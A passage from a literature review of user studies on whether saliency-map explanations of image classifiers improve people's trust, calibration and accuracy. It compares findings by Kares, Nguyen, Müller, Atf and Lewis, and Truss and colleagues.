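Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, had no group without maps, but their experiment is relevant to layout. They assigned graduates in information or communication technology to one of three attribution methods and analysed the answers of 166 people. One group saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Another saw maps from LIME, which hides patches of an image to find which ones affect the classifier's answer. The third saw maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose results look like a drawing of the object's edges.

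The background also differed by method. The Grad-CAM heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps lay over a faint one, and the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues chose these backgrounds to follow common practice, and they placed the original photograph directly above every map to reduce the disadvantage of the separate display.

Participants worked through 12 object categories. For each, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier labels correctly, and predicted its success on six more. At the end they rated their trust and satisfaction on five-point scales.

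| | Grad-CAM, overlaid | LIME, on faint photograph | Guided Backpropagation, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 21.3 points | 20.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 40% | 39% |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but ability did. People with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that the visible photograph may explain part of this advantage, because people don't have to overlay the map on the image in their heads. They suggest that future studies compare overlaid and side-by-side maps directly.

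The 0.03-point difference in trust between an overlay and a separate map does not clearly contradict the HEC Montréal result, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 points lower with the separate map to 0.34 points higher. The online gap of 0.46 on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.31 on a five-point scale, which is within that interval. Measured relative to the spread between people, the gap is half a standard deviation, which would be nearly half a point here and slightly outside the interval.

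The attribution methods may also have offset the effect of the layouts. Guided Backpropagation draws the object's edges, and in the HEC Montréal experiment, separate maps did best when people could recognise the object in them. Kares and colleagues had originally predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation. The study therefore neither repeats nor refutes the comparison of overlaid and separate maps, which still has no independent test. It does suggest that any effect of layout on trust is modest when each person sees only one display.

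The percentage estimates measure confidence in the system better than most measures in this literature, because they can be compared with the classifier's real accuracy. However, Kares and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction. An error of 18 points could mean that people overrated the classifier, underrated it, or did each about equally often. The average signed error for each group would show which display left people overconfident.

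### Whether more confidence would be deserved

A map that raised confidence would benefit users only if it also made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this with 320 laypeople in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its percentage score, and decided whether the label was correct. One experiment used all kinds of objects from ImageNet, and another used 120 dog breeds.

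Every participant saw the original photograph and worked with one kind of display throughout. Some saw no heatmap or similar photographs. Others also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the parts of an image that best preserve the classifier's score. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

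| Shown with the photograph, label and score | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference. On dog breeds, people with extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people without maps. In both experiments, people did about as well with the unrelated heatmap as with Grad-CAM, which suggests that they gained little from the classifier-specific information in the map.

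These figures come from a deliberately difficult set. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were for photographs that Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to fool the classifier. They also calculated accuracy for unaltered photographs, with correct and incorrect labels in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, this was 84.8% for people who saw only the label and score, and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. Automatically accepting every label with a score of at least 55% gave 80.8%.

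Heatmaps seem useless on the difficult set and fairly helpful on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more of the classifier's labels, which may explain the difference. Suppose a map makes users accept five more labels in every hundred, right and wrong alike. If 73% of labels are right, about the classifier's rate on ImageNet, users gain 3.65 points of accuracy on the right labels and lose 1.35 on the wrong ones, a net gain of 2.3 points. If only a third are right, accepting more labels lowers their accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy can therefore rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes.

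This can't be the whole explanation, because people shown the unrelated heatmap also did better than the automatic rule on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and they tended to *reject* more labels. But it is a reason to be careful about using average accuracy as evidence that the confidence a map inspires is justified.

Even on ordinary photographs of dogs, laypeople with or without a heatmap did worse than the automatic rule, which reached 81.1%. Most people know what a kettle looks like but can't tell a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog, and highlighting part of the dog's body doesn't show them the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues altered the dog photographs to fool the classifier, explanations tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

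The percentages would be different now, because the classifier, ResNet-34, labelled only 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and today's systems do much better. With fewer mistakes to catch, accepting more labels would raise average accuracy more, but it would also make people more likely to miss each remaining mistake. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure trust, so it is unknown whether the people who accepted more labels also felt more confident in the classifier.

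### Judging the classifier and judging the image

Müller's review of 68 user studies also found mixed results. Of these studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without them. Maps improved performance in at least some respect in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They are a rough guide at best, because a weak result in one condition counts as much as a strong overall one, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests.

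Müller distinguishes tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. In the first, people predict what the classifier will do or look for its faults, as Alqaraawi's participants did. In the second, they work out what the image shows, with the AI's help. Maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, and most consistently when people had to find out whether the classifier relied on something it should ignore.

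A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network used them. The location reveals the problem when a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, but not when it confuses two similar species of fox. In an ordinary classification task, people usually already know where the object is.

In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, which agrees with the reconstructed figures from Alqaraawi's experiment. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right, since a map of a wrong answer highlights misleading evidence. People who use a classifier in practice do both tasks at once, so the same map could help them notice that the classifier is unreliable and also draw them towards its wrong answer.

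Müller admits that the line between tasks about the AI and tasks about the image is not always clear. Nguyen's participants had to decide whether the AI's label was correct. Müller counts this as a task about the image because the answer depends on what the photograph shows, though it sounds like a task about the AI. Reclassifying a few such studies would change how strong the contrast looks.

Two of the results she describes concern calibration, and they conflict. Adebayo and colleagues found that people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one. Well-founded confidence should follow this pattern, although people did not completely reject the biased classifiers. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

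Müller says that maps often raise trust without improving performance, but her review left out trust ratings, so it supports only the claim about performance. Rong and colleagues reviewed trust across many kinds of explanation. According to Kares and colleagues' summary of that review, only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with random ones, found a positive effect. Müller's "often" is therefore fair, but developers can't count on maps to raise trust.

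Only two of the studies in the review varied how the map was drawn, so the review provides little evidence on how to draw one. Some of the null results might come from displays that were hard to read, but there is no way to tell from the review which ones.

### Studies since the 2024 review

Work since Müller's February 2024 literature search mostly supports her cautious view. Kares and colleagues' participants had a technical education and had passed a comprehension test, yet even the best group got 37% of its predictions wrong, compared with about 50% for guessing. Participants trusted all three kinds of map about equally, although one helped them more than the others.

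*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps improved experts' performance at finding manufacturing defects and reading medical images. These results are more encouraging than the bleak picture so far for tasks about the image, but they fit Müller's expectation that maps should help when the difficulty lies in finding something. She had to leave out studies of such tasks because they did not separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's answer. Unlike an elephant in an everyday photograph, a scratch on a metal part is hard to find, though it is easy to recognise once found.

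*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI and explanation. It found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so differences in one account for about 4% of the differences in the other. Only 20 of the studies used visualisation techniques such as Integrated Gradients, so the figure may not hold for maps on photographs. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who already like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy.

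Truss and colleagues tested what happens when a display becomes easier to understand. They showed 128 people explanatory graphics, including saliency maps, from seven scenarios, with and without a text about each graphic written by a language model. With the text, people's ratings of their understanding of the AI rose by 0.35 points and their ratings of their trust in it rose by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. The gains were largest among people who had seen the fewest such graphics before.

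Everyone in this experiment saw a graphic, so it doesn't show whether a map is better than none. It resembles the comparison of overlaid and separate maps because the underlying classifier stayed the same and only its presentation became easier to follow. Truss and colleagues found that the rise in trust came partly from people's feeling that they understood the AI, which can be mistaken. To test whether the extra trust was deserved, the researchers would have needed to include cases in which the AI was wrong and check whether the text made people trust it less in those cases.
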